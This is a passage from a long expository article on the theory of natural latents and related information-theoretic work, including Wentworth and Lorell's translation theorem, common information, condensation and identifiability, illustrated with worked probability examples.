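The conditions are necessary only if translation must be guaranteed in the worst case. Real learners seldom use a raw list of observations as their only explanation of something, and an Alice who knew more about Bob's habits might safely use a latent that isn't natural. Wentworth and Lorell accordingly claim only that their conditions are the most general ones "absent further constraints". Concepts that fail the conditions may therefore still be translatable in practice.

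### Two batches of coin flips

A worked example in Wentworth and Lorell's paper shows how the errors behave. Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which for a coin is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X1 and X2 are the two batches, the mediator Λ is the bias, and the redund Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

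The bias is an exact mediator, so ε_med is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly, but the second batch determines it only approximately, because the two medians may disagree if the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell computed the average uncertainty as 0.058 bits. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That range has a prior probability of 6%, and the uncertainty within it is at most one bit, so it adds at most about 0.06 bits to the average.

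With ε_red at 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch has no redundancy error, tracking the two errors separately reduces this to 0.058. The true uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is about three times the true value here but still small enough to be useful.

However, neither latent in this example is a good natural latent. The median is a redund but a very poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and roughly 2.9 of these remain once the median is known, because the median does not distinguish a coin with a bias of 0.6 from one with a bias of 0.9. The bias is a mediator but a poor redund, because it is a continuous quantity that no finite number of flips can determine exactly.

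*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore treats a die's bias as a natural latent only "to reasonable precision". If Carol rounds the bias to three decimal places, 1,000 flips leave about 5.6 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value, so it is far from being a redund. If she records only which tenth of the range the bias falls in, the redundancy error drops to about 0.3 bits, but the mediation error is then about one bit because each batch still provides information about where in that tenth the bias lies.

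More data do not remove these errors, but make them smaller relative to the information that the batches share. With a hundred times as many flips and intervals a tenth as wide, the errors stay about the same while the shared information grows by 3.3 bits. A continuous quantity such as a bias is therefore natural only in this relative sense. If the latent is instead which of two coins was flipped, the errors shrink towards zero as the batches grow.

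The exact frequency of heads in all 2,000 flips is a poor substitute for the bias. Someone who knows this frequency and the number of heads in the first batch can calculate the number in the second. The batches are therefore strongly dependent given the frequency, with a mediation error of about 5 bits. Neither batch alone determines the frequency, either. Wentworth and Lorell warned in 2023 that the most subtle mistakes in using natural latents involve cases like this, where the last few digits of a summary contain information that the underlying quantity does not.

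### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2. They may disagree about everything else, and Alice needs only two parts of the world on which they agree. But the agreement has to be exact. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy but not small differences in predictions, and in some cases a slight disagreement about rare events can break the guarantee. This is a serious restriction if one agent knows much more than the other. A chemist and a child may both predict that a kettle will be hot to the touch, but the chemist also predicts many details of the steam that the child doesn't, and the theorem covers only the predictions they share.

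Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same observables. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X1 and X2 as regions separated in space or time, though the mathematics does not require this. The earlier objection about the choice of variables therefore still applies. Temperature is a natural latent over chunks of gas, but a different division of the gas might have other natural latents or none. If Alice and Bob did not already share a division, the theorem would not help them find one.

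The remaining assumption is that Bob's latents are a mediator, or nearly one, so that they account for everything X1 and X2 have in common. This is a standard requirement for a model meant to explain its data. Someone who predicts one observable directly from the other can meet it by counting the observable they predict from as a latent, but an agent with a crude model, who has noticed only part of the connection between two things, does not. Mediation needs to hold only within each agent's own model, so X1 and X2 must be independent given Bob's latents according to his probabilities, whether or not those latents correspond to anything real.

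On these assumptions, natural latents avoid part of Quine's problem. The stuffing in a theory is whatever its observable consequences leave open, while each observable determines a natural latent almost completely. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to make their concepts last. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory explains all the interactions between them, then the new theory's latents determine any natural latents of the old theory over those parts, though not necessarily its other terms. Wentworth and Lorell had in mind cases such as general relativity, which reduces to Newtonian gravity under the right conditions.

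### What the guarantee leaves out

A function from Bob's latents to Alice's may exist without anyone being able to compute it. If Bob's only latent is an encrypted record of every particle in the gas, it determines the temperature, but Alice could not read the temperature from it without the key.

A milder version of this problem arises without encryption. A reviewer of the 2023 post by Wentworth and Lorell imagined a learner with so much computing power that it replaces the concept "tree" with a complete classification of all types of tree. The learner still has the information in "tree", as the theorem requires, but that information may not be easy to find. The reviewer thought this was acceptable for communication, where the learner can translate, but less acceptable for someone trying to read the concept directly from the learner's internal workings.

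The guarantee also runs in only one direction. Alice can express her natural latents in Bob's terms, but Bob may have many latents that are not natural, and nothing ensures that she can express those in her own terms. If Alice is a person and Bob an AI system, the assumptions above guarantee that the system contains information about her natural latents, but much of what it represents may remain foreign to her.

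Wentworth and Lorell propose that two agents who want to communicate could look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words to denote those latents. The agents would still have to work out which latent each word refers to, and which parts of the world that latent is defined over, because the theorem does not determine this.

The theorem also does not show that agents learn natural latents. Bob could memorise the whole of X1 and satisfy every assumption without having any concept that resembles Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that agents will tend to learn natural latents. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel has to discard whatever it doesn't need, which favours the smallest mediator. A system that must cope with the loss or corruption of individual inputs benefits from tracking what many inputs have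 in common, which favours the largest redund. Turning these reasons into theorems would require assumptions about learning that the translation theorem does not include. The reviewer of the 2023 post noted that nobody yet knew which properties of environments and agents lead to many natural latents.

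## When natural latents exist

The translation guarantee is useful only where natural latents exist, and most pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. Whether X1 and X2 have one depends on their joint table, which gives the probability of each combination of their values.

### The block condition

Let the rows of the joint probability table be the values of X1 and the columns the values of X2, and link a row to a column whenever the two can occur together. An exact redund must have the same value for a linked row and column, because each determines it. Its value therefore can't change along any chain of links. Wentworth and Lorell's *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025) uses this argument to find the largest exact redund, which is the outcome's group of rows and columns connected by chains of links. Sorting the rows and columns by group puts all the nonzero entries in rectangular blocks,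 one per group, and the redund is the label of the outcome's block.

A natural latent is both the largest redund and a mediator. An exact natural latent therefore exists only if X1 and X2 are independent within every block, in which case it is the block label.

An example in Karakasis and Saad's tutorial *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) uses three independent fair bits, A, B and C. X1 consists of A and B, and X2 consists of A and C:

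| | X2 = 00 | X2 = 01 | X2 = 10 | X2 = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X1 = 00** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 01** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 10** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X1 = 11** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

A labels the table's two blocks, and the remaining bits are independent within each block, so A is an exact natural latent. Now let X1 be 1 exactly when A and B are both 1, and X2 be 1 exactly when A and C are both 1. X1 and X2 still share 0.07 bits of information, but all four combinations of their values can occur, so the table has a single block. The observables are dependent within that block, so there is no exact natural latent.

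Most probability tables have no exact natural latent. If every combination of values has nonzero probability, the only exact redund is a constant, which is a mediator only if the observables are independent. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome that links two blocks means that a latent distinguishing them is no longer exact. Real measurements nearly always contain some noise, so the theory depends on approximate latents.

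### Two older measures of shared information

Information theorists studied the two halves of the definition separately in the 1970s. In 1973, Gács and Körner asked how much information two variables share, counting only what each variable determines on its own. Their measure is the entropy of the largest exact redund, the block label. In 1975, Wyner asked how much information a latent must carry about two variables to make them conditionally independent. His measure is the minimum of I(X1,X2;Λ), the information Λ provides about the pair, over all exact mediators Λ.

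The two measures bracket mutual information, and the gaps are errors of the kind that define natural latents. An exact redund Λ satisfies

H(Λ) = I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Λ),

so it falls short of the mutual information by its mediation error. An exact mediator satisfies

I(X1,X2;Λ) = I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1),

so it exceeds the mutual information by whatever each observable adds about Λ for someone who knows the other. Gács–Körner common information is therefore at most the mutual information, and Wyner's is at least as large. Either one equals it only when an exact natural latent exists, and then all three agree.

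The gaps can be wide even for two fair bits that disagree only 10% of the time. Their mutual information is 0.53 bits. Their Gács–Körner common information is zero because all four combinations can occur, so they have no exact redund. Wyner's measure is 0.87 bits, so any exact mediator must contain at least 0.34 bits more than their mutual information. The mediator that achieves this minimum is a hidden fair bit, and each observable is a copy of it with a 5.3% error rate. Karakasis and Saad point out that the Gács–Körner measure is also zero for any two jointly Gaussian variables that are not perfectly correlated, however large their mutual information.

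The two measures also differ in how hard they are to compute. Finding the blocks only requires following links in the table, but *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) proves that computing Wyner's measure is NP-hard, which means it probably has no efficient general algorithm.

### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell have used two definitions of an approximate natural latent. Both measure mediation by I(X1;X2|Λ), but they measure redundancy differently. The deterministic definition, used so far, has redundancy errors H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2). The stochastic definition uses I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2). It requires only that someone who knows one observable learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other. Adding the result of an unrelated coin flip to a latent raises both deterministic redundancy errors by one bit and leaves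 the stochastic errors unchanged.

The unknown bias of Carol's coin shows the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents. Once the first batch of flips is known, the second adds about half a bit of information about the bias, so the stochastic errors total about one bit, whereas the deterministic errors are infinite. If she records only which tenth of the range the bias falls in, the deterministic errors total about 1.6 bits. Rounding therefore turns a stochastic natural latent into a deterministic one with only modestly larger errors, which raises the question of whether something similar is always possible.

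The answer matters because each definition has an advantage the other lacks. A deterministic natural latent is a function of another agent's latents. With the stochastic definition, Alice could be sure only of expressing her latent as a function of Bob's plus random noise, and even that required assuming that their latents are related only through the environment. Wentworth and Lorell later wrote that this had put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in an earlier paper. But they worried that a theory limited to deterministic latents would apply to very little, because a Bayesian's latents usually remain uncertain even after all the observations have been made.

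Stochastic natural latents are also easier to find in data. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, one can look for three variables such that any one of them makes the other two nearly independent. A reader of that post gave the example of room temperature, a mirror that may fog up and a person who may have goose pimples. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature, but either might give nearly as much information about it as both together. The corresponding deterministic latent would be whether the temperature is low enough for both signs to appear. This works only if the two signs appear at about the same temperature.

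If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, the table must have the block form, and the block label is then a deterministic natural latent.

### A proof that failed

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case. They wanted to show that if a stochastic natural latent has errors of at most ε, there is a deterministic one with errors of roughly ε, where 2ε or 3ε would do. By August they believed that they had a proof themselves, with a factor of nine. It had three steps:

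1. Replace Λ with a new latent Λ′, drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given X1 alone. For someone who knows X1, X2 provides no information about Λ′, so one of the redundancy errors becomes exactly zero. A separate theorem was supposed to guarantee that the other errors grow only by a small factor.
2. Among the latents that are at least as good as Λ′ on every condition, choose one that can't improve on any condition without getting worse on another.
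3. Merge some of its values. Calculus shows that if two of its values can occur with the same value of X1, they imply the same probabilities for both observables, so merging them loses nothing. Afterwards each value of X1 is compatible with only one value of the latent, which is therefore a function of X1.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, who had planned to try for the bounty, studied the proof instead and after about 20 hours found a flaw in the theorem behind the first step. The theorem's proof scaled down most of the probabilities to make the differences between distributions tiny, then kept only the leading terms of a series. But the probabilities shrank as fast as the differences, so the omitted terms remained significant. Harwood and Gillen constructed a distribution for which drawing a new latent multiplied the error by more than ten. With Lorell's help, they then found distributions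 that make this factor arbitrarily large. In these examples, almost all the probability lies on one outcome. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own calculations and had taken them for rounding errors.

At first, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. However, the counterexamples refuted only the step, and the bounty conjecture could still be true. In October 2025 Lorell proved a version of the step for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each of two distributions with their average. The errors then grow to at most five times the original total. He was not sure whether the rest of the theory should use this measure.

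*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026) reports partial results on the original conjecture. It begins with two kinds of deterministic latent that are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X1;X2). A copy of one observable is an exact mediator, and its only error is the uncertainty about that observable given the other. Some deterministic latent therefore always has a total error no greater than the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1).

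For the bits that disagree 10% of the time, the best deterministic latent is a copy of either bit, with a total error of 0.47 bits. A stochastic latent can reduce the total to 0.27 bits. If the bits agree, it takes their shared value about 95% of the time, and if they disagree, it takes one of the two values at random. The ratio of the two totals peaks at about 1.82, when the bits disagree 11% of the time. Harwood and Gillen almost proved the conjecture for pairs of fair bits, but did not rule out that some quite different stochastic latent has a smaller error. Long computer searches over other pairs of bits and over variables with three values found no larger ratio.

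The simple latents can't lead to a general proof. A reader gave the counterexample of two 2k-bit strings whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared first half is an exact natural latent, but the best of the simple latents has an error of k bits.

### The proof of August 2026

Lorell's new proof applies to any two observables with finitely many values, however many. It states that some function Γ of the observables satisfies

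I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C · [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)]

for every latent Λ, where C is the same number for all distributions. A good stochastic natural latent therefore always comes with a deterministic one, whose total error is at most C times as large.

Lorell found the proof by spending about a month trying ways to have large language models write formal mathematics for the proof checker Lean. He considered the argument too ugly to write out in prose. An improved version uses the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2. Karakasis and Saad explain that for finite variables it equals 1 exactly when the table splits into separate blocks, so it is a natural measure of how close a table is to having a redund. For the bits that disagree 10% of the time, it is 0.8.

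To check that the Lean proof establishes the intended statement, a reader derived his own formal version of the conjecture from Lorell's result. He had written that version without any AI before Lorell's proof appeared.

In the first version C was 1,771, which is too large for most practical uses. If two observables share 10 bits, a constant latent already has a total error of 10 bits, so the theorem improves on that only if the stochastic errors total less than 0.006 bits. Readers soon reduced C to 698, with help from Anthropic's model Claude Fable, and later to 96, which raises the threshold in the example to about 0.1 bits. Another reader found that C can't be below 1.948. Lorell expects the true value to be around 2 and hopes for a constructive proof, which would show how to build the deterministic latent. The reader who found the lower bound also used GPT-5.6 to prove a version for more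 than two observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

He had also asked for a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one and only the redundancy errors may grow. That theorem is false. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample that uses the two noisy bits again. The stochastic latent reveals X1 with probability 1% and otherwise reveals nothing. It lowers the mediation error from 0.531 to 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors total 0.005 bits. A constant latent leaves the mediation error at 0.531 bits, so it doesn't qualify. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the probability of revealing X1 approaches zero.

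However, the total errors are almost the same for the constant latent (0.531) and the stochastic latent (0.530), so the theorem that Lorell proved holds easily. The counterexample fails if the mediation error is allowed to rise by a small fixed amount. A version that allows the mediation error to grow by a constant factor is still open.

### Is there always a largest redund?

In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had offered another $500 for a proof of a stronger conjecture, that any two observables have an approximately largest redund. This is a latent that is itself an approximate redund, is almost a function of the observables, and contains almost all the information in every other approximate redund. All the errors had to stay within a small multiple of the tolerance allowed for the other redunds. The conjecture would have implied the one behind the first bounty, made natural latents easier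 to compute, and supported a new version of the telephone theorem.

A reader sketched a counterexample in the comments to *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*. Suppose X1 and X2 each consist of 1,000 bits, and each bit of X1 independently disagrees with the corresponding bit of X2 1% of the time. A copy of any one bit of X1 is a redund to within 0.081 bits, so the largest redund would have to contain almost all the information in each of the 1,000 copies. But if its error can be at most three times 0.081 bits, the average error per pair can be at most 0.00024 bits. A latent this close to exact redundancy can contain hardly any information about a typical pair, because a noisy pair has no exact redund except a constant. Another reader later published a different counterexample that rules out every fixed multiple of the tolerance.

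The first reader suggested that the conjecture might still hold for variables with a sparse, hierarchical structure, which physics may tend to produce. The failure doesn't affect Lorell's theorem, because it assumes a latent that is a good mediator as well as a redund.

Information theorists have met similar obstacles. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (Banerjee and Griffith, 2015) examines attempts to divide the information that two predictors give about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, where synergistic information is available only from both predictors together. It proves that when the predictors are independent, no measure of redundancy based on common information can make all the parts non-negative. According to Chan and colleagues, Wentworth did not find such decompositions useful because he did not expect any definition of redundancy to behave well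 in small systems.

### How the world is cut into observables

Everything so far takes X1 and X2 as given. The earlier objection that two particles can be described either by their positions or by their centre of mass and separation also applies here. If both positions follow the same normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9, they share 1.2 bits of information, but the centre of mass and the separation share none.

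Describing the same system with different observables can also change its natural latent. Suppose two particles on a line are each at a distance of 1 or 2 from the origin, always on the same side, with all eight arrangements equally likely. If the observables are the two positions, the side is an exact natural latent and carries one bit. If the observables are the centre of mass and the separation (the first position minus the second), the separation is independent of the side, so the side is not a redund. The exact natural latent is now whether the particles are in the same place, which also carries one bit and is independent of the side.

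If the observables can be chosen freely, any property can be a natural latent. For example, if X1 consists of the property and some irrelevant detail, and X2 consists of the same property and an unrelated detail, the property is a natural latent over X1 and X2. Whether the hash of a DNA string is prime would then be as natural as temperature. The theory can therefore single out certain concepts only if something outside it restricts the choice of observables.

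Wentworth again answers that the local structure of physics provides the restriction. The exact boundaries often matter little. For example, temperature is a natural latent over almost any two large chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Jenner's counterexample, the centre of mass of many particles, is also less of a problem for a rigid object, because its centre can be worked out from the position and orientation of any large piece. The centre of mass is then a latent over local observables and need not be an observable itself. This does not work for the particles of a gas or the stars of a cluster, which do not move together rigidly.

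Another reader proposed considering many groupings of the variables at once and recording which groups determine a latent. The best latents would be those that many small groups determine. This removes the dependence on a single grouping, but it still assumes a list of basic variables. Someone who started with centres of mass and separations could follow the same procedure and get different latents.

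## Abstraction as compression

Which natural latents exist depends on how one divides the world into observables. An older approach instead considers a concept good if it shortens the description of the data, measured in bits. Whether two minds would arrive at the same concepts this way depends on what exactly they try to shorten.

### Two-part codes

Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, gets 700 heads, and wants to send the exact sequence to a friend who knows only the number of flips. A raw list takes 1,000 bits. A two-part code first gives the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits because there are 1,001 possibilities. It then specifies which of the sequences with 700 heads occurred, which takes about 876 bits. The total is about 886 bits, 114 fewer than the raw list.

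The number of heads acts as a model of the data, and the remaining bits describe whatever the model does not specify. The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that makes the two parts shortest in total. This penalises unnecessary concepts. Suppose the sender suspects that someone swapped the coin halfway through, and reports the heads in each half separately. If each half has 350 heads, the total rises to about 890 bits, so the description with one coin is shorter. If the halves have 400 and 300 heads, the total drops to about 855 bits, so the description with two coins is shorter.

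The principle gives less guidance on how precise the summary should be. The sender could also use 5 bits to send the coin's bias, rounded to one of 32 values, and then encode the flips in about 881 bits with a code designed for that bias. The total is again about 886 bits, so description length hardly distinguishes the exact count from a much coarser summary.

### Sufficient statistics for a single string

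Minimum description length requires a list of candidate models. In the 1970s Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a version that considers every model a computer could describe. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed general-purpose machine. A model of x is a finite set S of strings that includes x, and the two-part description uses K(S) bits to specify S and log₂|S| bits to pick out x within it. If this total is about equal to K(x), then S is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for x. The simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic, and it contains the string's regularities without its noise.

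Kolmogorov's structure function shows where the regularities end. For each budget α, it gives the size of the smallest set containing x that a program of at most α bits can describe:

h(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }.

Ignoring the fixed length of the decoding program, h starts at 1,000 for a typical sequence with 700 heads and falls to 876 once the budget reaches 10 bits, enough to state the number of heads. After that, each extra bit can only describe one more bit of noise, so h falls by one. The minimal sufficient statistic lies at the point where this steady decline begins.

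This approach separates structure from noise without assuming a probability distribution, but it has two well-known problems. First, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That program would itself be a short description of the string, contradicting the string's high complexity. Second, K depends on the machine. Its values on two general-purpose machines differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, which hardly matters for a very long string but can easily exceed 10 bits. A machine with an odd category built in can refer to that category in very few bits.

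Alexander Shen proved in 1983 that some strings have no simple sufficient statistic. Every sufficient statistic for such a string is about as complex as the string itself, so the string contains no concept in the theory's sense. Simple random processes almost never produce these strings, so they are more a gap in the general theory than a practical obstacle.

Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length but not its running time, which matters for real minds. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) objects that both Shannon's information theory and the algorithmic version imply that deterministic processing can't increase information, which fits badly with how computation helps learners with limited resources.

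### The information bottleneck

Two-part codes preserve every flip, but most concepts throw detail away. Henry Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, compares a photograph that takes up about 25 megabytes as raw pixels with a JPEG of it that takes up 3 and looks the same. To decide what can go, one has to specify what the summary is for. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek did this in 1999 with the information bottleneck. Given data X and a target Y, it looks for a summary T of X that minimises

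I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y).

I(X;T) is the number of bits the summary keeps about the data, I(T;Y) is the number of bits it provides about the target, and β is the weight given to each bit about the target relative to each bit kept about the data. If β is 1 or less, the best summary is a constant, because a summary can't provide more bits about the target than it keeps about the data. As β grows without limit, the best summary approaches a minimal sufficient statistic for the target.

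Let X be ten flips of a coin from the drawer and Y the coin's identity. At a very high β, the summary is the number of heads. At a lower β, it merges counts that support almost the same conclusion, such as nine and ten heads. The objective thus gives different summaries for different values of β, and the user has to choose both β and the target Y. Linguists have used the objective to explain how languages divide the colours.

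Natural latents correspond to a bottleneck in which the observables themselves are the targets. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proves that, among latents with a given entropy, the ones with the smallest mediation and redundancy errors are those that provide the most information about each observable, added up. Its equations imply that for a latent that is a function of two observables, the three errors add up to

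I(X1;X2) + 3H(Λ) − 2[I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ)].

Finding the best deterministic natural latent therefore means keeping the latent's entropy low and its information about each observable high, with a fixed relative weight on the two goals. Chan and colleagues had already noted that redundant information resembles a variant of the information bottleneck that minimises the summary's entropy.

### Condensation

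An ideally compressed file is usually unreadable until all of it has been decompressed. Condensation, which the alignment researcher Sam Eisenstat presented in a 2025 paper, scores descriptions by how little of them must be read to answer questions about parts of the data. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) illustrates this with an information desk that has a shelf of notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook relevant to any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, so it helps to have a shared notebook on, say, differential equations for questions about both fluids and populations.

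Formally, each latent Λ_S has a label S, the set of observables it contributes to. One must be able to rebuild each observable exactly from the latents that have it in their label. The score for a question about a set A of observables is

score(A) = Σ H(Λ_S | all latents whose labels strictly contain S),

where the sum runs over every label S that overlaps A. The conditioning reflects the fact that the clerk has always fetched the more general notebooks already. The score can't be lower than H(X_A), the entropy of the observables in question, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches that limit for every set A.

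*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from two words on that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The data contain one bit about the topic and one more bit about each word. The table shows how many bits one has to read under different arrangements.

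| Arrangement | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| One compressed file for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word stored separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic labelled with all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic labelled with words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The single file is good enough for ordinary compression, but under condensation it is better to store the topic as a separate concept with the right label.

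### When two condensations agree

Eisenstat proved that a perfect condensation exists exactly when each latent is a function of any single observable in its label and the latents form a Bayes net whose arrows run from larger labels to the smaller ones they contain. His main result is a correspondence theorem. If two agents have perfect condensations of the same observables, then for every label S, one agent's latents at S and at all labels containing S, taken together, are a function of the other agent's, and vice versa.

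The larger labels are necessary. In Kirchner's example, one agent might record for each word whether it comes first alphabetically within its topic, so that "cat" and "hammer" get a 0. Another might instead give a 0 to "cat" and "saw". One agent's record gives no information about the other's unless the topic is also known, in which case it determines the other's completely.

A more general version covers imperfect scores. Information may then leak from one concept into its neighbours, so one must consult a somewhat larger group of the other agent's latents. The bound on the remaining uncertainty grows with the departures from the ideal structure. *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates imperfect scores with 36 points on a plane in four clusters, which form two groups. A good condensation has a latent for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre, and one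 for the shape all the clusters share. Its scores fall slightly short of perfect because a single point shows only roughly where its cluster's centre is.

No single natural latent over all 36 points could do the same. It would have to include the cluster centres to make the points independent, but a point in one cluster doesn't reveal the centres of the others. Gillen and Chiang proved several results that relate the two theories. Any approximate natural latent gives an approximate condensation, in which the natural latent is labelled with all the observables and a copy of each observable is labelled with that observable alone. In the other direction, for any group of observables in a condensation, the latents that contribute to more than one of them together form a weak natural latent. This can be recovered when any one of the observables is left out, but not necessarily from each observable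 alone. If no latent is shared by only some of the group, the result is an ordinary natural latent. The agreement theorem for exact natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem.

Condensation always gives some description, because each observable can be stored separately, but there may be no description good enough for the theorem. Take two independent fair bits and a third that is 1 exactly when the two differ. Any two are independent, yet any two determine the third. One agent could treat the third bit as derived and store only the first two, labeling each as also contributing to the third. Answering a question about the third bit alone then requires reading two bits instead of one, while every other question requires the fewest bits possible. Another agent could treat the first bit as derived and do just as well. Neither arrangement is perfect, and the agents would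 disagree about which bits are basic. Natural latents don't help here, since no latent over all three bits satisfies both conditions.

Demski doubts that condensation is a good model of thought, because it ignores how much computation is needed and depends on people asking several questions at once. If they asked only one at a time, the most efficient scheme would compress each answer separately, and shared concepts would have no value. Kirchner used condensation to score features of small language models but did not test the theorem's prediction that two well-scoring sets of features agree.

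### Does the theory yield discrete concepts?

Condensation separates concepts that affect different observables, which helps to explain why a gear's speed and temperature should be separate concepts rather than some weighted sum of the two. If the only observables are patches of the gear, speed and temperature have the same label, so the theory merges them into one latent. If the observables also include the next gear, which responds only to speed, and a thermometer, which responds only to temperature, the two quantities have different labels. A mixture fits neither label, because one could not rebuild the thermometer's reading from a mixture alone.

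In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a looser standard, almost perfect condensation, which only requires that each latent can be recovered from any sufficiently large number of the observables in its label. One example is a set of biased dice, where each observable combines rolls of two dice and each die contributes to many observables. If two such condensations both have well-separated labels, he expects their latents to match one-to-one. Without that separation, each latent in one is still determined by a small number of latents in the other. He states these results without proofs. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that low scores imply the main conditions of the looser standard, but the converse needs a stronger assumption about recovering latents.

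Many real systems have structure at every scale. A tree's overall shape is easy to separate from the shape of a tiny branch, but an observer can learn much about the tree from a large limb. Eisenstat's simplest case is a random walk, in which a point moves one step left or right at each moment. One agent might summarise the walk by its position at the halfway time, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another might cut it at slightly different times. Both summaries are sensible, and a few variables from one are enough to estimate any variable in the other well, but no variable has an exact counterpart. It is an open question how far the theorem can account for such cases. Discreteness is therefore a property of some environments, and the theory doesn't imply that most of the world is discrete.

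### Natural latents without a shared distribution

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* drops the requirement that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the probabilities of the observables. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised learner that considers every program that could have produced its data and favours the shorter ones. The observables are now particular strings, x1 to xn, and program length replaces entropy. A string Λ is a mediator if Λ plus a separate supplement for each observable is about the shortest description of them all. A string Λ′ is a redund if, for each observable, Λ′ plus some supplement is about the shortest description of that observable.

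The theorem is that a short program can compute any redund from any mediator. As before, two natural latents over the same strings are therefore interchangeable, although the short program that translates between them may be too slow to use. The agents must still share the strings and the machine on which they measure program length, so the choice of machine partly replaces the shared distribution.

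The theorem's error terms also grow with the logarithm of the length of the data's shortest description. For the 1,000 flips, that logarithm is about 10 bits, the size of the count itself, so the theorem is useful only for concepts with much more content. Condensation has a related problem with strings. Recording one flip takes at least one bit, even for a very biased coin, so a description that keeps the flips separate gains nothing from knowing that 70% are heads. According to *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, it must either drop the 70% or group flips together, so that looking up one flip means reading more bits. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, suggests letting symbols count for different numbers of bits, so that a likely result could count for less than one, but he has not worked this out in full.

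Wentworth and Lorell use their theorem to explain how a customer can point at an unfamiliar drink, ask for "one of those", and get what they expected. Suppose the customer and the bartender have seen the same drinks, and each tries to sort them so that the drinks within a category have a natural latent and drinks in different categories share no information. If such a sorting exists, it is unique, because two drinks belong in the same category exactly when they share information. Both people then have the same categories and nearly equivalent descriptions of each.

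The assumptions are strong. Drinks have "nothing in common" only relative to background knowledge that the customer and bartender already share, such as that all drinks are liquids in containers. The customer and bartender must also agree on what counts as one drink, which Wentworth and Lorell call their "most egregious simplification". Natural latents may not exist for the drinks, and even if they do, the drinks may not fall into neat categories.

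## When data fix a model's hidden variables

Machine-learning researchers have proved theorems about when two learners with the same data must find the same latents, a property called identifiability. A model is identifiable if any two versions of it that give the data the same probabilities also have the same latents, up to a stated set of changes treated as harmless. The mildest changes are permutation, which lists the latents in another order, and rescaling, which measures them in other units. A more drastic change is an invertible linear map, under which each of one learner's latents may be a weighted sum of all the other learner's latents. For example, if one learner tracks a gear's speed and its temperature in Fahrenheit, a learner who uses Celsius has the same latents up to rescaling, while a learner who tracks two different weighted sums of speed and temperature has the same latents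 only up to a linear map.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work often conflated. Statistical identifiability means that every training run on the same data produces the same representation. Structural identifiability means that this representation matches the factors that generated the data. The convergence claim needs only statistical identifiability, since minds could share concepts that do not correspond to the true causes.

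### Rotating two independent latents

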